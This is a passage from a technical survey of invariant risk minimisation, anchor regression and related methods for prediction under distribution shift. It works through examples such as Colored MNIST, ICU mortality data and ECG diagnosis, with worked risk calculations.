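IRM divides a model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns those features into a prediction. It searches for the pair with the lowest total training loss, subject to $w$ being the best classifier on top of $\Phi$ in each training domain.

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \text{ for every } e$$

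If $\Phi$ includes colour, no single $w$ is best in both domains, because the best classifier gives colour more weight in the 90% domain than in the 80% domain. The same $w$ is best everywhere if $\Phi$ contains only shape.

Checking this condition exactly would require solving a separate optimisation problem for each domain at every step of training. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a simpler version, called IRMv1. It lets $\Phi$ produce the whole prediction, fixes $w$ at the number 1, and adds a penalty if multiplying the predictions by a slightly different number would reduce the loss in any domain:

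$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\rVert^2 \right]$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary training, and a larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on invariance.

The virus model shows how the penalty can work. In the first training domain, $N_1$ and $N_Y$ have variance 10, and in the second they have variance 20. For a predictor of the form $X_1 + c(X_2 - X_1)$, where $c$ is the weight on temperature, the penalty is zero in the first domain only if $c$ is 0 or 10/11, and in the second only if $c$ is 0 or 20/21. Only $c = 0$ makes the penalty zero in both domains, and it gives the causal predictor. The only other linear predictor with no penalty always predicts the average, and its error is twice the causal predictor's.

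### Where it fails

IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling the predictions would reduce the loss, a weaker condition than the original one in IRM. Kamath and colleagues showed that IRMv1 can miss the intended invariance even in very simple problems, and can then do worse in new domains than ordinary training.

In their example, shape agrees with the label 90% of the time in both training domains, while colour agrees 80% of the time in one and 75% in the other. One predictor outputs 0.96 when shape and colour both indicate +1, and 0.29 when shape indicates +1 and colour −1. Its penalty is zero in both domains, and its squared-error losses of 0.151 and 0.167 are lower than the causal predictor's 0.18, so its IRMv1 objective is lower however large $\lambda$ is. When colour agreement falls to 10%, its loss is 0.38, compared with 0.30 for ordinary training and 0.18 for the causal predictor. The original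 condition would exclude this predictor because, when it outputs 0.96, the average label is 0.946 in one domain and 0.929 in the other. The same equations have no such solution in the two-bit version of the standard Colored MNIST, so success there does not carry over to similar problems.

Rosenfeld and colleagues found that IRM can fail even with unlimited data from each training domain. In their Gaussian model with a linear representation, IRM recovers the causal predictor if there are more training domains than spurious features. With fewer domains, it relies on spurious features, and some predictor that uses only spurious features has a lower training risk than the causal one.

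For example, suppose there are two training domains and two spurious features, whose means are (2, 1) in one domain and (1, 2) in the other, and all features have noise of variance 1. Each spurious feature's mean changes between domains, but their sum has a mean of 3 in both, so it looks invariant. The sum also predicts the label better than a causal feature with a mean of 1. In a new domain with means of (−1, −1), the sum usually predicts the wrong class. A third training domain with means of (2, 2) would show that the sum isn't invariant, because its mean there would be 4, and no other combination of the two features would look invariant in all three domains. But an image may contain thousands of spurious features, and few datasets have that many domains.

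Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that, for non-linear models, some predictor nearly matches the causal one on the training domains and almost minimises the IRM objective. On a test domain far enough from all the training domains, it makes the same predictions as an ordinarily trained model on nearly every example. If the correlations reverse there, its accuracy is close to zero. A non-linear predictor can behave differently in different regions of the data, and the training domains provide no information about regions they do not reach. IRM's guarantee therefore does not hold under large shifts, where a causal predictor would be most useful. The theorem proves only that this predictor exists, and training may find a better one.

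### Hospital data with a planted correlation

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) compared ordinary training with seven alternatives, including IRM. One task was to predict whether an intensive care patient would die in hospital, using data from 30,680 patients. The models were trained on patients from three US regions and tested on patients from the South.

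On the original records, ordinary training scored 0.879, where 0.5 is chance. That was at least as good as a model trained in the South itself (0.852), so this shift caused no drop in performance for an invariant method to correct. Increasing the weight on invariance made predictions worse.

Zhang and colleagues then added a spurious feature, a copy of the outcome with some values flipped. In the test region they flipped 90% of the values, which reversed the correlation. The flip rate averaged 10%, 30% or 50% across the training regions, and neighbouring regions differed by 10 percentage points.

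| Average flip rate in training | Ordinary training | IRM | Best of the seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.305 | 0.347 | 0.400 |
| 30% | 0.694 | 0.704 | 0.726 |
| 50% | 0.865 | 0.862 | 0.872 |

The alternatives clearly beat ordinary training only in the first row, where the planted correlation was extreme. Even there, they all scored below chance, while a model without the planted feature scores about 0.87. In the last row, the feature was uninformative on average, so ordinary training produced a model that did not rely on it, and the reversal did little damage.

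How the researchers chose each method's settings mattered more than the method. The scores above come from the settings that worked best on held-out patients from the training regions. When Zhang and colleagues instead chose settings using a separate group of hospitals with a flip rate of 50%, the scores in the first row rose to 0.678 for ordinary training and 0.733 for IRM. They note that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz saw something similar on Colored MNIST, where most of the gains vanished if researchers could not use the test domain to choose settings.

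An extreme reversal also did not guarantee that invariant methods would win. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed patients so that the death rate in the training regions was 60% to 80% for men and 5% to 15% for women, compared with 10% for men and 50% for women in the test region. With sex among the features, ordinary training scored 0.652 and the best alternative scored 0.657. Ordinary training scored 0.766 without that feature, so deleting a feature known to be spurious helped far more than any method that did not use that knowledge.

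None of the seven methods beat ordinary training on chest X-rays from a hospital in Spain when the models predicted eight diagnoses together. For pneumonia alone, the best method scored 0.756 and ordinary training scored 0.718, but this difference was smaller than the spread between repeated runs of ordinary training.

### Do more varied training domains help?

*Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* (Zheng and Teng, 2026) argues that even ordinary training comes close to learning an invariant predictor when the training domains differ greatly. Its theorems state an upper limit on how often a predictor fails across domains, which falls as the domains become more different. The proof does not establish this limit, because it starts from Fano's lemma, which gives a minimum error rate, and then treats that minimum as a maximum.

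Their regression experiment has a different problem, which is that it changes the average noise in the spurious feature along with the number of domains. It compares three domains, where the noise has variances of 1, 2 and 3, with thirty domains, where the variances run from 1 to 30. Least squares on the pooled data gives the spurious feature a weight of about 0.33 with three domains and 0.06 with thirty. But thirty identical domains with a variance of 15.5 would also give a weight of 0.06, so the increase in average noise alone explains the improvement.

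The same issue affects Zheng and Teng's Colored MNIST results. They used about 6,000 training images and compared two pairs of training domains. Colour agreed with the label 90% and 80% of the time in one pair, and 90% and 50% in the other. The table gives accuracy in the usual test domain, where colour agrees with the label 10% of the time.

| Method | Trained at 90% and 80% | Trained at 90% and 50% |
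|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 28.3% | 49.5% |
| IRM, scale fixed at 1 | 42.8% | 50.1% |
| IRM, scale learned | 15.2% | 57.4% |
| Greyscale network | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Moving from the first pair to the second widens the gap between the domains from 10 to 40 points, but it also lowers the average agreement for colour from 85% to 70%. That is below the 75% agreement for shape, so the best rule for the pooled data no longer follows colour. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the wider gap from the effect of the lower average.

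IRM's results depended on whether the classifier's scale was fixed or learned. Arjovsky and colleagues fixed it because a model that learns the scale can shrink the penalty without changing its predictions. With a learned scale and similar domains, IRM relied on colour even more than ordinary training did. With a fixed scale, it beat ordinary training by about 14 points in the test domain, although its results varied widely between runs. Linear interpolation between the accuracies at 90% and 10% agreement gives a break-even point near 39%. The correlation therefore had to reverse before the invariant method won in this experiment, and at the break-even point both networks did slightly worse than guessing.

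This is partly because the greyscale network had few images to learn from and scored only about 65%, ten points below the best possible. For a network that recognises shape this poorly, colour is the better clue even at 70% agreement. Too little data can therefore make ordinary training rely on a spurious feature that the best rule for the same distribution would not follow.

The clinical study has a cleaner comparison. Zhang and colleagues added noise correlated with the outcome to patients' recorded weight, and varied how much the strength of that correlation differed between regions while keeping its average constant. At one average strength, widening the difference raised the score of ordinary training from 0.388 to 0.556 and that of the best alternative from 0.440 to 0.655. Even here, ordinary training improved partly because recorded weight varied more in the pooled data and so became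 a less reliable predictor.

### Why ordinary training uses features it does not need

Nagarajan and colleagues describe two imbalances, geometric skew and statistical skew, that lead models to rely unnecessarily on spurious features. Both can have this effect even when data is plentiful and a causal feature predicts the label perfectly.

Geometric skew arises because training tends to favour classifiers with small weights. Typical examples, where the spurious feature matches the label, outnumber atypical ones, so they usually include harder cases. Fitting those cases with the causal feature alone takes larger weights.

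Suppose, for example, that shape has a strength of at least 0.5 in typical images and at least 1 in the few atypical ones, while colour always has a strength of 1. The classifier must give every training image a score of at least 1 in favour of the correct class. A classifier that uses only shape needs a weight of 2. The solution with the smallest sum of squared weights gives shape 1.33 and colour 0.33, because colour raises the scores of typical images with faint shapes, and the atypical images have shapes clear enough to reach the required score despite their colour. Both classifiers get every training image right, but on a new image with a shape strength of 0.2 and the wrong colour, only the shape-only classifier is right.

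Statistical skew arises during training, when gradient descent gives weight to a common spurious feature early on, as in the earlier example where colour counted more than shape after the first step. Once most examples have a small loss, gradient descent reduces that weight slowly, so it can last through any practical length of training. Copying the atypical examples until they are as numerous as the typical ones removes statistical skew but not geometric skew, because the hardest examples stay the same.

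Label noise can add to the problem, but its effect depends on whether the spurious feature follows the label before or after the noise. On Colored MNIST, colour follows the label after the random flips, so it contains information about the flips that shape lacks. With 85% average agreement, the best rule follows colour only if more than 15% of the labels are flipped. If colour instead matched the original label 85% of the time and a quarter of the labels were then flipped, colour would agree with the final label only 67.5% of the time and would give no information beyond shape. A network could still come to rely on colour through the skews or, as Sanyal and colleagues found with other features, by memorising the wrong labels.

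### When can a method learn the invariant predictor?

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, calculate how much data the task requires. They assume normally distributed features and a linear relation between the causal features and the target. Each spurious feature is a multiple of the target plus noise, and only the multiples differ between domains. If $k$ of $d$ dimensions are causal, there are $|\mathcal{E}|$ domains, and $\gamma$ measures how much the spurious features vary between them, the number of examples needed per domain is proportional to

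$$n^* \propto \frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}$$

Well below this number, every method makes large errors on some problems of this kind. Doubling the variation between domains cuts the data needed to a quarter. Dividing the data among more domains does not change the total needed.

The formula also requires the domains to differ in every spurious direction, which takes at least $d - k + 1$ domains, the same threshold as in Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear result. With 20 features, 4 of them causal, that is 17 domains. Zhou and colleagues used only four domains in their simulations, yet raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of causal features correctly identified from 20%, no better than chance, to 100%. Four were enough because each simulated feature was either causal or spurious, unlike pixels, which mix the two, so a method could test the features one at a time.

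Even with enough data, learning an invariant predictor may take too much computation to be practical. Zhou and colleagues construct problems that an exhaustive search can solve with a moderate number of examples but no fast algorithm can, assuming that a related problem of finding a few relevant features among many is hard. They do not derive this assumption from an established conjecture, and their problems are worst cases. The task becomes easier if only a few features are causal, or if the spurious features' correlations with the target visibly change between domains while the causal features' correlations stay the same.

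They also trained networks on a version of Colored MNIST in which the colour flip rates of the training domains differed by 0.4:

| Method | 500 examples | 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale network | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Network trained to suppress colour | 74.5% | 91.5% |
| IRM | 72.0% | 91.0% |
| Ordinary training | 69.0% | 90.0% |

IRM's lead over ordinary training was three points with 500 examples, about the size of the variation between runs, and one point with 2,000. The extra data improved every method far more than switching methods did. The greyscale network gained 11 points, all from learning shape better.

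These accuracies are not comparable with the earlier ones. With the usual 25% of labels flipped, a greyscale network could not exceed 75%, so the test labels here must be much cleaner. Shape is then nearly enough to predict the label, and ordinary training's score of 90% means that colour did little harm.

Other results in the paper fit the theory less well. When the training domains did not differ at all, IRM still beat ordinary training by seven points in the worst group, 61% to 54%. IRM can't identify colour as unstable without differences between domains, so its advantage must have another source. When the flip rates differed by 0.8, IRM led by eight points, 84% to 76%, so both methods had improved by about the same amount. If two equally large domains differ that much, colour agrees with the label between 40% and 60% of the time on average, which leaves ordinary training almost no correlation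 to use. On Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, Zhou and colleagues likewise created their "high diversity" setting by removing the bias that the training domains shared.

A better test would keep the average agreement at 85% and widen the gap between two equally large domains, from 85% and 85% to 90% and 80%, and then to 100% and 70%. The pooled data would have the same distribution each time, so ordinary training would give the same results apart from random variation. Any improvement in IRM's results would have to come from the differences between the domains.

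## Which predictor should one use when the size of the shift is uncertain?

If the shift has a known limit, the best choice is often a predictor that keeps the spurious feature but gives it less weight, because its worst-case risk is lower than that of either the causal predictor or the all-features predictor. If unlabelled data from the new domain are available, one can sometimes use them to relearn how the spurious feature relates to the label there. As before, figures that do not describe a published experiment come from direct calculation.

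### The best predictor for a shift of limited size

In the linear model with one cause $C$ and one effect $E$, the noise in the target has variance $s$, the noise in the effect has variance $t$, and the new domain adds a shift of mean square $d$ to $E$. A predictor of the form $C + w(E - C)$ has the risk

$$R(w, d) = (1-w)^2 s + w^2 (t + d)$$

The causal predictor has $w = 0$ and the all-features predictor has $w = s/(s+t)$. Suppose we know only that $d$ is at most $D$. The risk grows with $d$, so the worst case is $d = D$. The weight that minimises the risk there, and the resulting worst-case risk, are

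$$w_D = \frac{s}{s+t+D}, \qquad R(w_D, D) = \frac{s(t+D)}{s+t+D}$$

With $s = t = 1$ and $D = 2$, the weight is 1/4, half of what least squares learns in training:

| Mean square of the shift, $d$ | All features ($w = 1/2$) | Bounded shift ($w = 1/4$) | Causal ($w = 0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 1.125 | 1 |

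At $d = 2$, the intermediate predictor has a risk of 0.75, while the other two both have a risk of 1. If no shift occurs, its risk is only 0.125 higher than that of the all-features predictor. Even if the guess for $D$ is too low, the intermediate predictor has a lower risk than the causal one until $d$ reaches $s + t + 2D$, which is 6 here, three times the assumed limit.

The intermediate predictor's worst-case risk is lower than the causal predictor's by $s^2/(s+t+D)$. This difference shrinks as $D$ grows but never reaches zero, so the causal predictor is optimal only in the limit of infinite $D$. At $D = 18$, the intermediate predictor puts a weight of 0.05 on the effect and has a worst-case risk of 0.95.

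If people can estimate how likely different shifts are, they can replace the limit $D$ in the formula for the weight with the average of $d$, because the average risk depends only on that average. For example, if there is a 90% chance of no shift and a 10% chance of $d = 20$, the average is 2, so the best weight is again 1/4. If the large shift happens, the predictor with this weight has a risk of 1.9, compared with 5.5 for all features and 1 for the causal predictor. Anyone who could not tolerate a risk of 1.9 should choose a smaller weight.

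The result is different if the shift weakens the spurious feature's relation to the target instead of adding an error to the feature. In the normal model with $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, suppose the spurious mean keeps at least a third of its size. The classifier with the best guarantee then gives the spurious feature a third of its training weight. It scores at least 87.6%, compared with a guarantee of 84.1% for both the all-features and causal classifiers, and it scores 95.8% if nothing changes. But if the correlation could disappear completely, no classifier can guarantee more than the causal classifier's 84.1%, so the causal classifier is already optimal even though the possible shift is finite.

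A compromise may also bring no benefit. On the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, a classifier has to follow either shape or colour when they conflict. Choosing between them at random gives an accuracy between those of the two rules, so one of the two rules always has the highest guaranteed accuracy.

### Anchor regression

The calculation above assumes that we know which feature will shift. Anchor regression, introduced by Rothenhäusler and colleagues, learns this from the training data. It needs an anchor, a variable that records the source of differences within the training data, such as the hospital, year or experimental batch. Nothing else in the model may influence the anchor. The method uses the anchor only during training.

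Let $R_b = Y - X^\top b$ be the error of a linear predictor with coefficients $b$, with all variables measured from their averages. Let $P_A R_b$ be the part of the error that the anchor $A$ can predict linearly. If the anchor is a domain label, this part is simply the average error in each domain. Anchor regression chooses $b$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R_b - P_A R_b)^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P_A R_b)^2\big]$$

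The first term measures how much errors vary within domains, and the second measures how far each domain's average error is from zero. At $\gamma = 1$ the terms sum to the ordinary mean squared error, so the method is least squares. A larger $\gamma$ more heavily penalises predictors whose predictions are on average too high in some domains and too low in others.

As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, the method becomes instrumental-variable regression, which uses only the variation in the features that the anchor explains. If the anchor affects the target only through the features and is unrelated to any hidden cause, this limit gives the causal coefficients. In the two-gene example, the coefficient is $(4+\gamma)/(2+\gamma)$, which falls from 1.67 at $\gamma = 1$ towards the causal value of 1 as $\gamma$ grows.

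The coefficient need not approach the causal value as $\gamma$ grows. Suppose the training domains differ in the hidden gene instead, which is higher by 1 in one domain and lower by 1 in the other. The coefficient then rises from 2.33 at $\gamma = 1$ towards 3, moving further from the causal value. Moving in this direction helps protect against larger shifts in the hidden gene, but using the causal coefficient does not.

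Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that anchor regression minimises the highest mean squared error over a set of shifts. The set contains shifts in the directions in which the anchor moved the variables in training, up to $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times as large. With $\gamma = 4$, the guarantee covers shifts up to twice as large as those in the training data. The proof assumes a linear causal model in which the new domain adds a shift to one or more variables but leaves every coefficient and the distribution of the noise unchanged.

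The parameter $\gamma$ in anchor regression plays the same role as $D$. If the training domains shift $E$ by amounts with mean square $a$, anchor regression gives $E$ the weight $s/(s+t+\gamma a)$, so setting $\gamma = D/a$ gives the predictor for shifts up to $D$. If $E$ never shifted between the training domains, $a$ is zero and no value of $\gamma$ reduces the weight on $E$.

### How much does it help on real data?

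Rothenhäusler and colleagues tested the method on 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. They predicted the counts from temperature, humidity and wind speed, with the day as the anchor. They trained each model on four fifths of the period, tested it on the remaining block of consecutive days, and computed the average squared error for each test day. At the 90th percentile of these daily errors, $\gamma$ of about 2 worked best and gave a 10% improvement over least squares. At the 5th percentile, the best $\gamma$ was about 0.35. Protection therefore reduced the error on bad days but increased it slightly on good ones. The 10% is probably slightly optimistic, because they used the test days to choose $\gamma$.

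The gains in medicine are smaller. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) uses the source dataset as the anchor and predicts creatinine, a measure of kidney function, 24 hours ahead. A version of the method for non-linear models improved predictions on only some datasets, reducing the mean squared error by about 1% on four unseen datasets from intensive care units and by about 3% on one from a children's unit.

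Without domain labels, one can try to construct an anchor. *Anchor Data Augmentation* (Schneider, Goshtasbpour and Perez-Cruz, 2023) groups similar training examples into clusters, treats the clusters as domains and creates altered copies of the examples for a range of values of $\gamma$. Networks trained this way did as well as or better than those trained with other augmentation methods, but on some datasets the gain was marginal. The clusters may also have little to do with how a future domain will differ.

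### Judging the next shift from past ones

To choose $\gamma$, Rothenhäusler and colleagues recommend holding out whole training domains, fitting the model on the rest for several values of $\gamma$, and picking the value with the lowest error at, say, the 90th percentile of the held-out domains. They prefer this to their formula for normally distributed data, which gives a $\gamma$ of 2.7 for the 90th percentile.

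Choosing a predictor by holding out one training domain at a time assumes that future domains differ from the training domains about as much as the training domains differ from one another. Colored MNIST violates this assumption. Colour predicts the label better than shape does in both training domains, so we would choose the colour-based predictor whichever domain we held out, and it would fail in the standard test.

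Having few training domains is a problem even when future shifts resemble past ones. With five domains whose shifts follow a normal distribution, the estimated mean-square shift has a standard error of about 70% of the true value. A future shift can also affect a feature that was stable in all the training domains, in which case the training data do not fully determine the worst-case risk. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) finds that the ranking of robust methods changes drastically in this situation, so the method that is best when the training domains cover every possible direction of shift may not be best here.

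### Measuring covariate and concept shift

One can also measure the distance between domains directly. *NICO++* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) proposes one measure for covariate shift and another for concept shift. The covariate shift measure is the largest change, from one domain to the other, in how much any two models disagree with each other. It is zero if the domains contain the same kinds of image. For concept shift, the paper calculates how often the correct labelling rule in the training domain disagrees with the one in the test domain, first on training images and then on test images, and reports the lower and the higher figure.

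Their own dataset, also called NICO++, has about 232,000 photographs of 80 kinds of object in settings such as grass or water. They compared it with five older datasets:

| Dataset | Covariate shift | Concept shift, lower to higher |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.33 | 0.43 to 0.54 |
| DomainNet | 0.30 | 0.25 to 0.61 |
| VLCS | 0.26 | 0.30 to 0.52 |
| Office-Home | 0.24 | 0.35 to 0.51 |
| MNIST-M | 0.23 | 0.24 to 0.45 |
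| NICO++ | 0.34 | 0.15 to 0.19 |

These figures are hard to use for choosing a predictor. Nobody knows the true labelling rules, so the figures rely on networks trained on each domain instead. A network that has never seen a sketch may fail to recognise a dog in one, and that failure adds to the measured concept shift. This probably explains the high values for PACS, whose true concept shift should be close to zero.

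The concept-shift measure also needs labelled data from the test domain. Anyone who has such data would do better to compare the candidate predictors on them directly. One can still compute the measure between past domains, but using the result as a forecast again assumes that the future will resemble the past.

Whether the causal predictor wins depends on which features shift and how much weight the model gives them, so even a perfect measure of total concept shift would not be enough to tell. If the total is zero, however, the best all-features predictor remains the best, at least on inputs like those in training. Zhang, He and colleagues argue that a good benchmark should have little concept shift, so that the task is solvable, but the reversal condition requires a concept shift large enough to make the all-features predictor lose to the causal predictor.

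Requiring invariance hurt performance on NICO++, where concept shift is low. In one comparison, with six domains for training and four for testing, invariant risk minimisation scored 68% and ordinary training scored 78%. Some of that gap may be due to the difficulty of training with the method rather than to the loss of useful features.

### When discarding a covariate costs accuracy

Knowing how the data arise can help when past domains are uninformative. A clinic that plans to buy cheaper thermometers can look up their accuracy and use it to set $D$, even if it has used only one kind so far. More often, people know which mechanisms can change but not by how much. They can still make a mistake by discarding a feature just because its distribution differs between domains.

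*Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (Blaas, Goliński and colleagues, 2024) studies this mistake in models that diagnose a disease from a biomarker, such as an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity. Both the disease and a covariate such as age or body mass index affect the biomarker. Many published models use the ECG or X-ray alone, although the patient's age is on record.

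Suppose the covariate is also a cause of the disease, and the new population differs only in how common each value of the covariate is. Blaas and colleagues show that a model that uses both the biomarker and the covariate is then subject only to a covariate shift, while dropping the covariate generally creates a concept shift, as leaving out exposure did in the epidemic example.

They simulated three situations, with a covariate that has two values:

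- **Dropping it is costly.** A high biomarker suggests disease for one value of the covariate and health for the other. The training population has 40% of patients in the second group. As that share changes, the model with the covariate stays as good as one fitted to the new population. The model without it deteriorates, and Blaas and colleagues report that it does worse than a random predictor once the share is above 80%.
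- **Dropping it hardly matters.** The disease affects the biomarker much more strongly than the covariate affects the disease. Both models stay close to the best possible accuracy under every shift.
- **Keeping it can be harmful.** The covariate is not a cause of the disease, but a hidden factor links the two, and the strength of the link changes. Either model can then be the better one, depending on the size of the shift and the other settings.

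Only the third situation has a break-even shift of the kind calculated earlier. Blaas and colleagues suggest identifying it by checking whether the disease is equally common in both populations at each value of the covariate. The check requires only the covariate and the diagnosis for some patients in the new population, or medical knowledge that the rate at a given age is the same in both populations.

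They applied the check to a public collection of 21,837 ECG recordings, raising the share of test recordings from patients over 74 from 25% to as much as 90%. Disease rates within each age group stayed roughly constant because the researchers created the shift by selecting recordings by age. Adding age to the model helped slightly for some diagnoses and did not reduce its ability to rank patients by risk. This matches the second situation. A real hospital with older patients might also differ in referrals or equipment, which this test does not cover.

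### Worst-case bounds from a causal diagram

Partial transportability uses such knowledge more systematically. The researcher draws a causal diagram and marks every variable whose mechanism may differ in the new domain. An algorithm then searches the causal models that fit both the diagram and the training data for the one in which a given classifier has the highest error. That error is an upper limit on the classifier's error in the new domain if the diagram is right and the search succeeds.

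Jalaldoust and colleagues also use the search to train a classifier. After finding the worst domain for the current classifier, their method adds data generated from that domain to a collection and retrains the classifier to minimise its highest error across the collection. On Colored MNIST, the first generated domain links almost every label to one colour, so the classifier learns to use colour. The next domain swaps the colours. To do well in both, the classifier has to rely on shape, and its worst-case error drops to about 25%, the best possible. Networks trained with invariant risk minimisation and Group DRO had worst-case errors of 65% and 90%. Those methods did not have the diagram, which shows that only the colouring can change, so they were at a disadvantage.

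The predictor with the best guarantee need not be causal. The example with ten binary causes also includes an effect that copies the label 90% of the time by a mechanism that never changes. The training method selected this effect. A classifier that uses only the effect is wrong in 3% to 5% of cases in the three domains and can never be wrong in more than 10%, compared with 20% for the causal classifier.

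A diagram of this kind shows what can change but does not limit how much. Even if the colouring might change only slightly, the bound allows for a complete reversal, so the classifier is more conservative than necessary. An error in the diagram is more dangerous, because the guarantee does not cover changes in a mechanism that the researcher marked as fixed. A new virus variant or a new eligibility rule for food stamps could be such a change.

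### Relearning the spurious feature in the new domain

The methods so far fix the predictor before any data arrives from the new domain. In *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023), Eastwood, Singh and colleagues instead use the stable features to learn how the spurious ones relate to the label in the new domain. This requires a batch of unlabeled examples from that domain.

Suppose that in a new version of Colored MNIST, 30% of the red digits have a shape that indicates class 1. Shape is right 75% of the time, whatever the colour. If $q$ is the share of red digits whose label really is 1, then

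$$0.75\,q + 0.25\,(1 - q) = 0.3$$

so $q = 0.1$. Red used to suggest class 1, but now it suggests class 0 with 90% reliability, and we have found this out without a single label.

The general method follows the same steps. The stable predictor first assigns each new example a provisional label $\hat{Y}$. A second classifier learns to predict these provisional labels from the spurious features $z_s$. The method then corrects for the errors in the provisional labels, which are right with probability $\epsilon_0$ in class 0 and $\epsilon_1$ in class 1:

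$$P(Y = 1 \mid z_s) = \frac{P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid z_s) + \epsilon_0 - 1}{\epsilon_0 + \epsilon_1 - 1}$$

The stable predictor's probabilities provide estimates of $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$, as long as those probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time. Finally, the method adds the log-odds from the stable and spurious features and subtracts the log-odds of the label's overall frequency, which would otherwise be counted twice.

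With enough unlabelled data, this gives the best possible classifier for the new domain, however large the shift and whether the correlation has weakened, vanished or reversed. The stable predictor only has to be better than chance, though a weak one makes the denominator small and so requires more data.

On the standard Colored MNIST test, the method scored 88.1%, compared with 72.1% for a network trained on greyscale digits and 89.9% for one trained on labelled data from the test domain. The gains on PACS were smaller. Adaptation raised the stable predictor's accuracy by two to three points in each of the four styles, and the adapted predictor was the best or joint best of the tested methods in three of them. On the tumour images of Camelyon17, all the methods performed about equally well once properly tuned.

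The method assumes that the stable and spurious features are independent within each class. Without this, unlabelled data may not be enough. For example, let $A$ and $B$ be two fair coin tosses. The label could be 1 only when both are heads, or only when $A$ is heads and $B$ is tails. The features have the same distribution in both cases, and so does the label given $A$, so the unlabelled data can't show how $B$ relates to the label. The assumption is not always essential in practice. On simulated data that violated it, adaptation raised the score from 74.9% to 88.6%.

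Chest X-rays probably also violate the correction's assumption, which here is that the stable predictor misses collapses equally often with and without a tube. A tube lets the lung re-expand, so a collapse tends to be less visible in patients with a tube. A stable predictor that looks only at the lung would miss many of these cases and give them the wrong provisional label, so the method would underestimate how strongly a tube suggests a collapse. The method also needs a stable predictor, and techniques for learning one from images often fail.
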